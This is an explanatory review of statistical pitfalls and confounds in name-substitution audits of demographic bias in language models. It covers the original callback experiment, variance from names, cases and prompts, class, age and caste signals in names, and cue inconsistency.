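# Confounds and statistical pitfalls in name-substitution studies of language models

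## How a name-substitution study works

A name-substitution study tests a language model for demographic bias. The researcher takes a text, such as a résumé, loan file or patient description, changes only the personal name in it, and compares the model's answers. The text is called a case, and each answer to a prompt is called a run.

A researcher gives a model a résumé for a sales job, headed "Emily Walsh", and asks whether to invite the applicant to an interview. In a fresh conversation, the researcher sends the same résumé headed "Lakisha Washington". The schools, employers and dates are identical, so the qualifications cannot explain a difference in the answers. Because one résumé provides little evidence, the researcher repeats the exchange over hundreds or thousands of cases, usually with several names for each group. The group contrast is the average difference in answers between the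 two groups of names on the same cases.

Not every audit changes only the name. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. The versions also differed in honorific, pronouns and descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. All five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions. A follow-up on 300 of the résumés measured the effects of these differences separately. Where the name, honorific and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive wording accounted for the rest.

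### The field experiment behind the design

The names Emily and Lakisha come from a study in labour economics, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. They invented the applicants because employers see things about real applicants that surveys don't record, so a racial gap in survey data may reflect something the researcher cannot observe. Earlier researchers had sent matched pairs of actors to interviews, but no two actors are quite alike, and the actors knew what the study was about.

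Bertrand and Mullainathan took first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, choosing those far more common among babies of one race than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that respondents did not readily associate with either race. They answered most advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave a Black name to one résumé in each pair. The outcome was whether the employer called or e-mailed to offer an interview.

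Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and résumés with Black names 6.45% of the time, with 2,435 résumés in each group. The absolute difference is 3.20 percentage points, but in relative terms White names received 50% more callbacks. An applicant with a White name needed to send about ten résumés to get one call, and an applicant with a Black name about fifteen. Keita and colleagues cite a later field experiment with more than 83,000 applications that found a smaller gap, with distinctively Black names lowering the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

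Some gap would appear by chance even if no employer looked at the names. The standard error measures how large such a chance gap typically is. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of 100 answers that each have an even chance of being right, where the number of right answers typically differs from the expected 50 by about 5. Quadrupling the number of observations only halves the standard error of a gap. For the 3.20-point callback gap, the standard error is about 0.8 points.

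Extending the estimate by about two standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval, here about 1.7 to 4.7 points. Intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of an experiment. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if names made no difference, and here it is below one in ten thousand. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is under 0.05. A very small p-value is good evidence that the gap isn't due to chance, but it provides no evidence about which feature of the names caused it.

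### From employers to language models

Researchers reused the names to test language technology well before chat models existed. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) looked them up in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear around it in a large body of text. The White names were closer to pleasant words than the Black names were. The researchers assumed that nearness to pleasant words could stand in for an interview invitation, since the test involved no hiring decision.

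Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, repeated the experiment on chat models. They tested each of 334 résumés under four names from the original list, one for each combination of race and gender, with matching pronouns. They asked GPT-3.5, Bard and Claude whether the résumé suited a given job category, and detected no gap by race or gender. The method has since spread beyond hiring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), for example, applies it to patients.

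In a recent hiring audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) instructed fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether a candidate should get a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles, and the two profiles in a pair differed only in first and last name. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the group, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for profiles with White names.

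Pairing matters as much as sample size. In Wang's example, a ten-point lead between two exam candidates means more if both sat the same paper, because neither can have had easier questions. Bertrand and Mullainathan could pair applicants only by employer. They could hardly send one employer the same résumé twice, so the applicants differed in content, layout and cover letter, and only random assignment evened out these differences. Employers treated the names equally for 1,166 of the 1,323 advertisements, mostly because they called nobody, but favoured the White names for 111 and the Black names for 46. If names made no difference, those 157 unequal cases should split about evenly. A language model with no memory of the previous conversation can judge identical text under both names.

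In the GPT-3.5 results, only the profile with the White name got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the profile with the Black name did in 443. Both profiles got the same verdict in the other 22,628 pairs, which therefore contribute nothing to the gap. Dividing the difference of 510 by all 24,024 pairs gives the gap of 2.12 percentage points, for which Gao and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43. They tested significance with McNemar's test, which shows that a split as uneven as 953 to 443 would be very unlikely if each name had the same chance of getting the only yes in a pair.

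Gao and colleagues discount the earlier null result from Veldanda and colleagues because the 334 résumés differed in education and experience. That objection seems misplaced, since every résumé appeared under all four names and the differences balance out. The weakness is in the analysis, because Veldanda and colleagues used a test that ignores this pairing and ran it separately for three occupations, with around 110 résumés in each. Even if a model approved nine résumés in ten, the standard error on a racial gap would be close to 3 points, so the test could easily have missed a gap of 2 points.

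### Why audits can disagree

A table in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) shows that audits published from 2023 onwards found bias in opposite directions. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler and colleagues, 2024) reported that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, and Tamkin and colleagues (2023) found the same in Claude 2.0. An and colleagues (2024), Armstrong and colleagues (2024), Lippens (2024) and Salinas and colleagues (2025) reported the reverse. A second audit by An and colleagues (2025) found an advantage for women but a penalty for Black men. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that two models preferred female names when choosing among candidates but gave them lower salaries when setting pay one candidate at a time. Differences between models cannot explain all of this, because GPT-3.5 alone showed evidence of bias in both directions, and Veldanda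 and colleagues found no racial or gender gap in it.

To see how this can happen, it helps to write a single answer as a sum:

*answer = group effect + effect of the particular name + case + prompt wording + run-to-run noise*

Statisticians have long split test scores into a sum of terms. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, does this for a model's output, with terms for the item, the prompt wording, the model and the repeated run. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses only item, wording and run. A name study also needs terms for the group and the individual name. The sum should include a constant for the model's general level too, but it is the same for everyone and drops out of any comparison.

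The researcher wants to measure the group effect but observes only the total score. Suppose a model scores a résumé out of 100, and the general level, the strength of the résumé and the wording of the prompt together put the score at 71. For reasons unrelated to their groups, the name Emily adds 2 points and the name Lakisha subtracts 1. Noise adds 1 point to each, so the scores are 74 and 71. The gap is three points even though the group effect is zero. Other values of the same terms could hide a real group effect.

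Averaging over a paired design removes part of the problem. If both names go into the same cases under the same prompt, the case and wording terms are equal on both sides and cancel. The name terms do not cancel, since the two groups have different names. Nor is the gap itself bound to be the same for every case and every wording. Leaving out some finer interactions, the squared standard error of the group contrast is about

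*2N/k + C/m + W/q + 2R/t*

Here N is the variance (the square of the typical spread) of name effects within a group, and k is the number of names per group. C is the variance of the gap between cases, and m is the number of cases. W is the variance of the gap between wordings, and q is the number of wordings. R is the variance between runs of an identical prompt, and t is the number of runs per group.

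Some invented but unremarkable numbers show what follows. Let name effects typically differ by 3 points, the gap by 5 points between cases and 1 point between wordings, and repeated runs by 4 points. With four names per group, 100 cases, one wording and one run of each prompt, the standard error is about 2.4 points. Raising the number of cases to 10,000 barely moves it, to 2.3. Going back to 100 cases and using forty names per group brings it down to 1.3. Yet a researcher who counts only cases and runs would report a standard error of 0.06 for the 10,000-case study and call almost any gap significant. Messing found the same pattern in simulations of model evaluations generally: the more items, the more often the usual confidence interval misses the truth, because the error from wording and model choice does not shrink with the number of items. (If the question really concerns only these eight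 names under this one prompt, the name and wording parts drop out. Hardly anyone has that question.)

Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates show how much the choice of names can affect the result. The rate was 13.1% for Kristen, 7.9% for Emily, 9.6% for Ebony and 5.5% for Lakisha. If the experiment had used only Kristen and Lakisha, the gap would have been 7.6 points. With only Emily and Ebony, it would have been 1.7 points in favour of the Black name. They caution that each female name appeared on only about 200 résumés, so chance alone could produce such a spread.

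The measured group effect can include more than race. To a reader, Emily and Lakisha may also differ in apparent age or family background, and the group effect includes any such association that most names in a group share. Adding more names, cases or runs does not remove it. Bertrand and Mullainathan stated that they had manipulated how racially distinctive a name sounds, and they checked separately whether social class could explain the result.

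Run-to-run noise is easier to deal with, provided researchers measure it. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variance in outputs to differences between runs of the same model. A one-word hiring verdict may well vary less between runs than creative writing does. Still, a researcher who asks only once under each name cannot tell whether the name changed the answer or it would have changed anyway. Many audits, including the one by Gao and colleagues, use a temperature of zero to limit randomness in the model's choice of words. Messing points out that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

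Results also depend on how answers are recorded, which answers are missing, and how many comparisons the researcher tests. A yes-or-no question can hide a real difference, since scores of 74 and 71 both become "yes" if the model's threshold is 60. Refusals and unreadable answers leave missing data, which may be more common for one group than the other. A researcher who tests twenty combinations of group, task and model should expect about one to be significant at the 0.05 level even if there is no group effect in any of them.

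The group effect can depend on whether the model rates candidates singly or ranks them side by side, on how long the case is, and on whether the model treats a pair of texts as a test because they differ only in a name. It can also change from one model to the next. In Gao and colleagues' audit, none of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names. Two audits that find opposite effects may therefore both be correct about the model and task that each examined.

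## What a name signals besides race and gender

Survey researchers study what a name suggests by showing people only the name and asking them to guess things about the person. The evidence is strongest for class and age, both of which correlate with race in American surveys.

### Social class

Bertrand and Mullainathan rejected the explanation that résumés with Black names received fewer callbacks because the names suggested a poor background. They had assigned home addresses to the résumés at random. If Black names mainly suggested a disadvantaged background, an address in a richer, better-educated or Whiter neighbourhood should have helped Black applicants more than White ones. Such addresses brought more callbacks overall, but they did not help Black applicants measurably more. The callback gap was also no wider for jobs that involve dealing with people, where employers might care more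 about background.

Their most direct test used Massachusetts birth records to calculate, for each first name, the share of mothers who had finished high school. If class explained the gap, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks than other names of the same race and gender. The correlation was negative in all four combinations of race and gender, though none was statistically significant.

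This was a weak test. With about nine names per combination, a rank correlation has to reach roughly 0.7 to be significant, and each callback rate came from only about 200 résumés for a female name or 70 for a male one. The test also compares names only within a race. If employers assumed that everyone with a Black name on the list was poorer than everyone with a White one, class could produce the entire racial gap with no correlation within either group. Finally, birth records describe the families who chose a name, and employers' impressions of those families may be wrong.

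For *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 people in the United States to type in the race or ethnicity they associated with a series of names. He recruited them through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 200 first names came from New York birth records, which list the mother's race and education, so he could choose pairs that were similar in race but different in education, such as DaQuan and Jabari. About 92% of the children with each name have Black mothers, but 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

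Respondents recognised Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the names came from the quarter with the least-educated mothers, but only 59.5% of the time when they came from the quarter with the most-educated mothers. White names showed a weaker pattern in the opposite direction, with 64.0% recognition in the least-educated quarter and 75.7% in the most-educated. A researcher who keeps only the most reliably recognised names will therefore tend to select Black names from poorer families and White names from better-off ones. The names in the callback experiment fit this pattern. Of White girls with one of those names, 91.7% had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 83.9% of all White girls. Black children with one of the experiment's Black names were less likely to have such a mother than Black children overall, though the difference was negligible for the male names.

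Surnames also affect whether people perceive a name as Black. Respondents recognised Black first names 82.5% of the time with a typically Black surname such as Washington, but 66.5% of the time with a typically White one. Gaddis points to a field experiment that combined ordinary first names with Black surnames and found no discrimination. Employers may not have noticed the applicants' race.

That survey measured perceived race, so it doesn't show that readers think of DaQuan as poorer than Jabari. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues measured perceived class directly in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), using five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 full names. Three surveys asked about the likely education and income of a person with the name, and a fourth asked people to type in a social class. Respondents rated White and Asian names highest,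 Black names lower and Hispanic names lowest. In the first three surveys, they answered a question about race beforehand, which might have influenced their other answers, but the fourth asked only about class and the pattern was similar. Perceived class varied considerably within each race in that fourth survey, but most White names were rated above most Black names. A comparison within each race, like the one with mothers' education, would miss most of such a difference between White and Black names.

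The fifth survey comes closest to a résumé, because it stated the person's education. Each of 1,858 respondents read one sentence saying that someone had a high school degree, a bachelor's degree from a state school or one from an Ivy League school, then chose a class for that person. With either of the first two degrees, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class. The Ivy League degree made the difference much smaller but did not remove it. So stating the applicant's education in a case does not necessarily cancel the class signal. Crabtree and colleagues caution that their questions made people think about class, while an employer skimming résumés may never think about it.

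A researcher could try to match names on class. Gaddis (2023), in *Signaling Class*, collected class ratings of 636 full names from 7,695 respondents and compared them with birth records. The class background of the families who use a name strongly affected the perceived class of Black names but only slightly affected that of White names, so the choice of Black names offers most of the scope for matching. However, readers often fail to recognise the Black names of better-educated families as Black, so a closer match on class may weaken the study's racial signal.

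### Age

Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, asked 830 respondents to guess people's ages from their first names alone. Each respondent rated up to ten of 228 names, and each name received between 18 and 70 ratings. The average guesses ranged from 16 years for Cayden to 66 for Deloris, with Jamal at about 30, Emily and Lakisha both at about 32, and Greg at about 39. Overall, respondents judged the Black names from the callback experiment to be significantly younger than the White ones, even though all came from records of babies born from 1974 to 1979, which suggests that birth records are a poor guide to how old a name sounds.

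Researchers cannot easily remove the age confound by choosing names that suggest an older Black person, because Leroy was the only name in the survey that respondents clearly saw as Black and also judged to be over 40.

The difference carries over into current audits that reuse these names. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on hiring, lending and emergency triage with profiles that mention no age, and it makes no claims about age. But by Johfre's ratings, its ten White first names average about 38 years and its ten Black ones about 33. Where a case gives no dates, the name is the only clue to age, and a lender or triage nurse may have reasons to treat a 38-year-old and a 33-year-old differently. A graduation year on a résumé would probably outweigh the name as a clue.

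Johfre also provides the main contrary evidence on class, noting that, unlike in earlier findings, names in this survey only weakly signaled whether someone's parents had gone to college. This may be because the question concerned the parents rather than the person, or because Johfre did not set out to pick names that differed in class. The differences were small, but they followed race closely. Across the 228 names, the correlation between seeming White and seeming to have college-educated parents was 0.67.

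### Religion and foreign origin

An audit that varies religion through names usually varies apparent origin too. In the name lists from *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), the Christian men have names like John Smith and Peter Jones, and the Muslim men have names like Mohammed Ali and Tariq Sheikh. A model that treats them differently could be responding to religion, to a foreign background or to both. The lists of Christian and Jewish women, however, share six of their ten first names, including Rachel and Hannah. For those women, only the surname can signal religion, as in Rachel Miller and Rachel Levy.

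*Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (2026), which concerns financial questions, can separate the effect of religion from that of Arab origin because it uses both Muslim names, such as Mustafa and Khadija, and Arab Christian names, such as Boutros and Charbel. If a model changes its answer only for the Muslim names, religion is the more likely cause. If it changes its answer for both groups, Arab origin is more likely. The control works less well for women because Christian names like Marina, Veronica and Caroline may not suggest an Arab background at all.

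Readers may also fail to make the distinctions that an audit intends. *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* reports a survey in which 990 people from the ethnic majority in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, each rated ten names from a list of 180 Belgian, Moroccan, Turkish, Congolese and Polish names. Respondents had little trouble identifying gender. They could mostly tell Belgian names from foreign ones, but found it hard to say whether a foreign name was European, let alone which country it came from. If an experiment gives one applicant a Moroccan name and another a Polish one, many readers may therefore see both simply as foreign. The survey also asked how religious and how educated the bearer of each name seemed, and *Different names, different discrimination?* uses the survey's ratings to study discrimination in renting.

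In the United States, the problem of foreign origin mainly affects Hispanic names. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers about each of their 30 names. The volunteers judged people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings, and people with Black or White names in none. Two of the models they asked gave similar answers, at 70% for a Llama model and 100% for a Qwen model. Morla and colleagues therefore decline to interpret any of their results for Hispanic names as an effect of race. Researchers who want better-matched names can consult *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, for which American respondents rated 600 full names on race, citizenship, income and education.

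### Region and caste

In India a surname can indicate caste, though how clearly varies by region. The studies below examined what models infer, not what human readers do. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) checks a model's guesses against official records of people's caste, including land records from the state of Bihar and lists of elected village heads in Rajasthan. The model sorts each name into one of four categories: Scheduled Castes (the historically disadvantaged Dalit communities), Scheduled Tribes (indigenous communities), "other backward classes" and everyone else.

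In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash chose the right caste category for 75.3% of the Bihar names but only 57.7% of the Rajasthan names. Many people in Bihar have a surname that belongs to one caste, such as Paswan or Dusadh, and the model identified 93.3% of the Scheduled Caste landowners there. Names in Rajasthan seem to have fewer such markers. Two caste audits of the same model could therefore differ because their names came from different states.

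This affects how to interpret caste audits that find no effect. *Invisible Filters* (2025) varied region, caste and gender through the names of candidates in Indian interview transcripts. Across four models and 400 data points, neither region nor caste had a statistically significant effect on the scores. Gender had small effects on hireability and on how positive an impression the candidate made, but these effects disappeared in follow-up comparisons.

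Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, put surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Tribes, and other surnames for comparison, on résumés for 14 jobs in India. They found no significant difference in the scores from four models, though some individual pairs of names scored differently. On one weakened résumé for an IT job, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 points out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. On a legal résumé the difference went the other way, with Nemotron-3-Ultra giving "Sneha Yadav" 78 and "Sneha Jha" 55. The researchers picked out these pairs afterwards, so the examples are not evidence of a caste effect in either direction. Roy and colleagues cite two studies that did find caste bias. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues (2025) documented caste stereotypes in models' answers, and Zaveri and Shah (2025) found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often.

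A null result on caste is reassuring only if the models recognised the castes, and the Rajasthan figures suggest that they often can't. The choice of surnames adds to the doubt, because Roy and colleagues group Yadav with the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, although it is better known as the surname of a community that most Indian states place among the Other Backward Classes. In a parallel test with American and South Asian first names, Nemotron-3-Ultra scored groups significantly differently in 29 comparisons, so at least one of the four models does respond to names. The other three showed no significant differences.

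### What models read from American names

An audit of a language model depends on what the model infers from a name, and the surveys show only what people infer. Morla and colleagues compared the two using their own list, with five names for each combination of gender and racial group (White, Black or Hispanic). They showed each name, without a profile, to two commercial models, a Llama model and a Qwen model, and asked for the person's race, gender and social status and how familiar the name was. The ten volunteers answered similar questions.

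The models and volunteers identified the intended race every time. The volunteers identified the intended gender 97.3% of the time, and all the models agreed on the gender of 93% of the names.

The models differed widely in the class they assigned to names. One gave Black names a lower status in 93% of its ratings, Qwen in none, and the volunteers in 56%. No model or volunteer gave a White name a lower status. With the same thirty names, an audit of one model may therefore compare groups that differ in both race and class, while for another model the groups hardly differ in class. Testing the names beforehand on people or on another model doesn't show which is true of the model being audited.

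These percentages have two limitations. The researchers recruited the ten volunteers themselves, so 56% is only a rough estimate for people in general. Also, a model's answer to a direct question about status may not show what it uses when it scores a loan application. It could state the stereotype when asked but ignore it in the decision, or the reverse.

The volunteers also rated how easy each name was to pronounce, since people may judge a name more kindly if they can say it easily. Black names were rated easiest, averaging 4.89 against 4.60 for White names (higher is easier), though Morla and colleagues had expected White names to be easiest. In the four hiring tests where names made a statistically reliable difference, White male names received the lowest scores. They were also the second hardest of the six sets to pronounce, which might have explained the low scores. The researchers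 then removed every name with the surname Schroeder, including the hardest of all, Geoffrey Schroeder. White male names still came last in three of the four tests, and in two of them the effect grew. The researchers call this weak evidence against pronunciation as the explanation.

### How common a name is, and how a model splits it

A language model can handle names differently for reasons unrelated to what they suggest about a person, such as how common they are. A model learns about a name from the texts that contain it, and a rare name appears in few texts. If a model favours common names, and the White names in an audit are more common than the Black ones, the result will look like racial bias.

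People may have a similar preference for familiar names. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no systematic tendency for the more common names in each group to receive more callbacks. However, when volunteers rated the familiarity of names similar to theirs in *AgentFairBench*, Black names scored 3.01 out of 5, against 3.95 for White and Hispanic names. The two commercial models rated the Black names lower still, at 2.37 and 2.87.

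Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of a name's popularity from the effects of race, age and gender. They gave five small open models a sentence with a gap, such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday", and asked which of two first names fitted better. From 300,000 answers they estimated how much each trait of a name raised or lowered its odds of selection. A positive number in the table means the model favoured popular names or names typical of White people.

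| Model family | Popularity | Whiteness |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Gemma | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Llama | 0.03 | −0.06 |

Popularity clearly had a larger effect than race in three of the five models, about the same effect in Qwen, and almost none in Llama. The effect sizes depend partly on how the researchers coded each trait, so comparing them closely would be unwise. The researchers' summary that the models prefer White names doesn't hold for Gemma and Llama, where the estimate is slightly negative. Still, a researcher who ignored popularity could easily have mistaken some of its effect for an effect of race. The models were choosing a name to fill a gap, which is very different from deciding on a job application.

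The other difference is in how names are tokenized. Before processing text, a model splits it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A frequent name like Emily is often a single token, while a rarer one like Lakisha may consist of several tokens that also occur in unrelated words. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) is about this disparity. Since the names of minorities are often rarer in English text, the number of tokens can differ between groups and become another proxy for race.

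Bhetwal and colleagues found no sign that the number of tokens in a name mattered. The names that the models chose most often had about as many tokens as the average name. However, their test had little chance of detecting an effect, because most of the names came from lists of the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and 2010s. Those lists leave out the rarest names, which are the most likely to split into many tokens. They also relied on a graph to judge the effect and left token counts out of their statistical model.

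In search systems, a name's spelling alone can change a score. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) measured how well short professional profiles matched a query such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" when only the first name changed (Neha to Jasmine, for example). The system, a version of ColBERTv2, finds the best match in the profile for each query token and adds up the results, so Kong could trace every change in the total to individual query words. In 55,440 swaps among 60 names, the contributions of grammatical words such as "who" and "is" changed 1.44 times as much as those of "experienced" and the profession word.

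One might suspect that a model reacting to a name through words as empty as "who" has picked up something about identity. But a smaller comparison produced the same pattern with invented strings of letters. These also moved the total score by an average of 13.7%, against 11.4% for real names, though they belong to no demographic group. (Each figure rests on only five pairs of strings or names, and an invented string also takes away a recognisable name, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

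Kong then tried to predict each name's effect on the grammatical words from the other 59 names. The race and gender associated with a name accounted for 10.9% of the variation, its short letter sequences alone for 12.8%, and gender alone for 14.3%. Letter sequences, race and gender together accounted for 18.6%. Kong did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. Even if the letters had predicted the effect clearly better, the result would have been hard to interpret, because parents in the same community often choose names that look alike. Lakisha, Latoya and Latonya share both their first two letters and their racial association, so comparing such names with one another cannot show whether the system responds to the letters or to the race.

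## Whether a name effect is an effect of race or gender

Suppose a model recommends lower salaries to users with Black names than to users with White names. A researcher who concludes that the model responds to race relies on three premises:

1. The names differ only in the group they signal.
2. The model reads that group from the name.
3. The response to the name stands for the response to the group, so another sign of the same group would change the answers in a similar way.

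A conclusion about gender needs the same three.

### Names that signal more than a group

Political scientists call the first premise information equivalence. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, define it for studies that give people different versions of a scenario. Let Z be the version that person i reads, and let B be that person's beliefs about everything in the background that the researcher does not want to change. The two versions are information equivalent if, for every reader,

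*Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0)*

In a name study, Z is the name and B includes the applicant's apparent class, age and birthplace. The equation holds only if changing the name leaves these impressions unchanged. Random assignment can't guarantee this, because it doesn't control what readers infer from a name. If the equation fails, the difference between the two versions is still an effect of the name, but it may be larger or smaller than the effect of perceived race, or have the opposite sign.

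Readers who are told one fact tend to infer others that usually go with it. In the main experiment by Dafoe and colleagues, 3,080 Americans read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Those who read that it was a democracy thought it more likely to be rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States, though the basic scenario mentioned none of this. A name should likewise change beliefs about anything people associate with race, as the surveys on class and age confirm.

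Adding details to the scenario only partly helps. The researchers also repeated an earlier experiment on welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. When the description included a rating of the applicant as a worker, the name had less influence on respondents' beliefs about things such as work experience and criminal record. It still affected whether they thought the applicant had grown up poor or would soon have another child.

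A better remedy was to include a chance event in the story that determined the trait. In one version of the nuclear scenario, a gunman shot the country's president, who either survived, preserving democracy, or died, leading to a military coup. Respondents could then infer little else about the country from its type of government, and their other beliefs differed much less between the two outcomes. This method doesn't work for race, since it is hard to imagine an event that randomly assigns someone a race.

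An unintended signal biases the result only if it affects the decision. In *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, Landgrave and Weller (2021) tested this by emailing 4,460 American state legislators, posing as a college student who wanted help registering to vote. They used twelve male names, four each for White, Black and Hispanic senders. In a separate survey, about 65 people rated each name. Over 80% of raters saw both Jamal Gaines and Kobe Jefferson as Black, but 45% called Jamal Gaines working-class, compared with 22% for Kobe Jefferson.

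Landgrave and Weller found that legislators' reply rate fell by 2.9 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of raters who called a name working-class, and this relationship held within each racial group. The reply rate was 7.3 points lower for Hispanic names and 3.4 points lower for Black names, though the difference for Black names was not statistically significant. On a stricter outcome, whether the legislator explained where to register, the rate was 3.3 points lower for Hispanic names, but this gap shrank to 0.1 points after adjusting for perceived class.

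The weakness is that the 4,460 emails used only twelve names. Perceived class varied only between names, so a quirk of one or two names could produce much of the pattern. The effect of class was only just significant when the regression included all five perceived traits.

Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, used ten times as many names and reached the opposite conclusion. They reanalysed 6,951 emails sent to state legislators under 123 names. They looked up the first names in the voter records of almost 9.3 million people and scored each name on its bearers' income, education, housing and turnout. Among white legislators, the race of the name had a correlation of 0.33 with the reply rate. Within each racial group, neither this score nor the bearers' party affiliation significantly predicted replies, and the fifteen correlations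 averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. The racial gap remained after adjusting for the score and party affiliation.

But voter records describe the people who have a name, and Gaddis found that for White names this is only loosely related to what readers assume about them. Landgrave and Weller therefore have the better measure of what names suggest, although Butler and Homola have the better sample of names. Class probably affects some replies, but neither study shows that it explains the racial gap. A finding about legislators also may not hold for a language model, which could associate the same names with quite different things.

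### Whether the model notices the group

The models that Morla and colleagues tested identified the intended race every time, but they were given full names without any other context. Models identified race far less reliably in a much larger study, in which the name was one detail in a request for advice.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million prompts to test GPT-5.2 and two small open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. In each prompt, a user asked a medical, salary or legal question, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss. The researchers chose questions whose proper answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled a Black or White user, and where possible a man or woman, with four kinds of cue:

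- a first name, in a note at the top that imitates a chatbot's memory of the user
- dialect, with the question rewritten in African American Vernacular English
- an earlier conversation that someone from the group had held with a chatbot
- a stated label in the memory note, such as "Black male"

They then asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often each model guessed Black when the prompt had a Black cue. The ranges cover three lists of names and two collections of conversations.

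| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 | OLMo2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Changing only the list of names quadrupled the rate at which GPT-5.2 recognised Black names. The list it recognised best contains names like Tyquan and Lakendra, and the one it recognised least includes Naomi and Vernon. LLaMA and OLMo2 nearly always guessed White when a prompt had no racial cue, and OLMo2 did the same when the cue was a name, dialect or an earlier conversation. As with caste, a model may therefore give equal advice under Black and White names only because it did not distinguish the names by race.

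However, a model's guess about race does not always show what influences its answers. OLMo2 never guessed from dialect that a writer was Black, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower when the question was in dialect, so the wording apparently changed the answer without the model identifying a race.

Tonneau and colleagues found that when the models guessed a user's race, their answers usually followed the guess more closely than the race the cue was meant to signal. GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more to users it guessed were Black than to those it guessed were White, while the intended race made a difference of only $238. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the study because the researchers controlled the cues but not the guesses. The names that a model recognises as Black may also differ from the others in apparent class or age.

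### Different cues for the same group

If a model responds to the group itself, different cues to that group should change its answers in similar ways. To test this, Tonneau and colleagues took the model's average answer to each question with a cue and subtracted its answer without one. They then correlated the changes from different cues across questions. A correlation near 1 means that two cues raised and lowered the answers to the same questions.

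The changes depended more on the kind of cue in the prompt than on the group it signalled. Changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same. The average correlation was about 0.66 between different kinds of cue signalling the same group, and about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. The changes under the three name lists correlated at about 0.99, although the lists had few names in common.

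The 0.99 doesn't prove that names reliably measure a response to race, because Black names and White names also correlated with each other at about 0.99. Most of the change must therefore come from something all the names share, such as the memory note. Format also explains some of the disagreement between cues, since an earlier conversation adds well over a hundred words to a 42-word prompt. All the changes are measured against the same no-cue answers, so chance errors in those answers raise every correlation.

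The group contrast is more informative because most of these shared effects cancel. For each cue, the researchers divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least one cue gave a ratio above 1 and another gave a ratio below 1, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. When users asked GPT-5.2 whether something that had happened to them was illegal, the rate of "yes" answers ranged from 4.1% lower to 2.4% higher for Black users, depending on the cue.

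Many of the reversals are tiny, though. With around a million prompts per name list for each task, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. LLaMA's legal advice counts as a reversal with ratios from 0.950 to 1.000, so no cue favoured Black users by more than 0.05%. Only three of the eight reversals have ratios more than 1% from equality in both directions.

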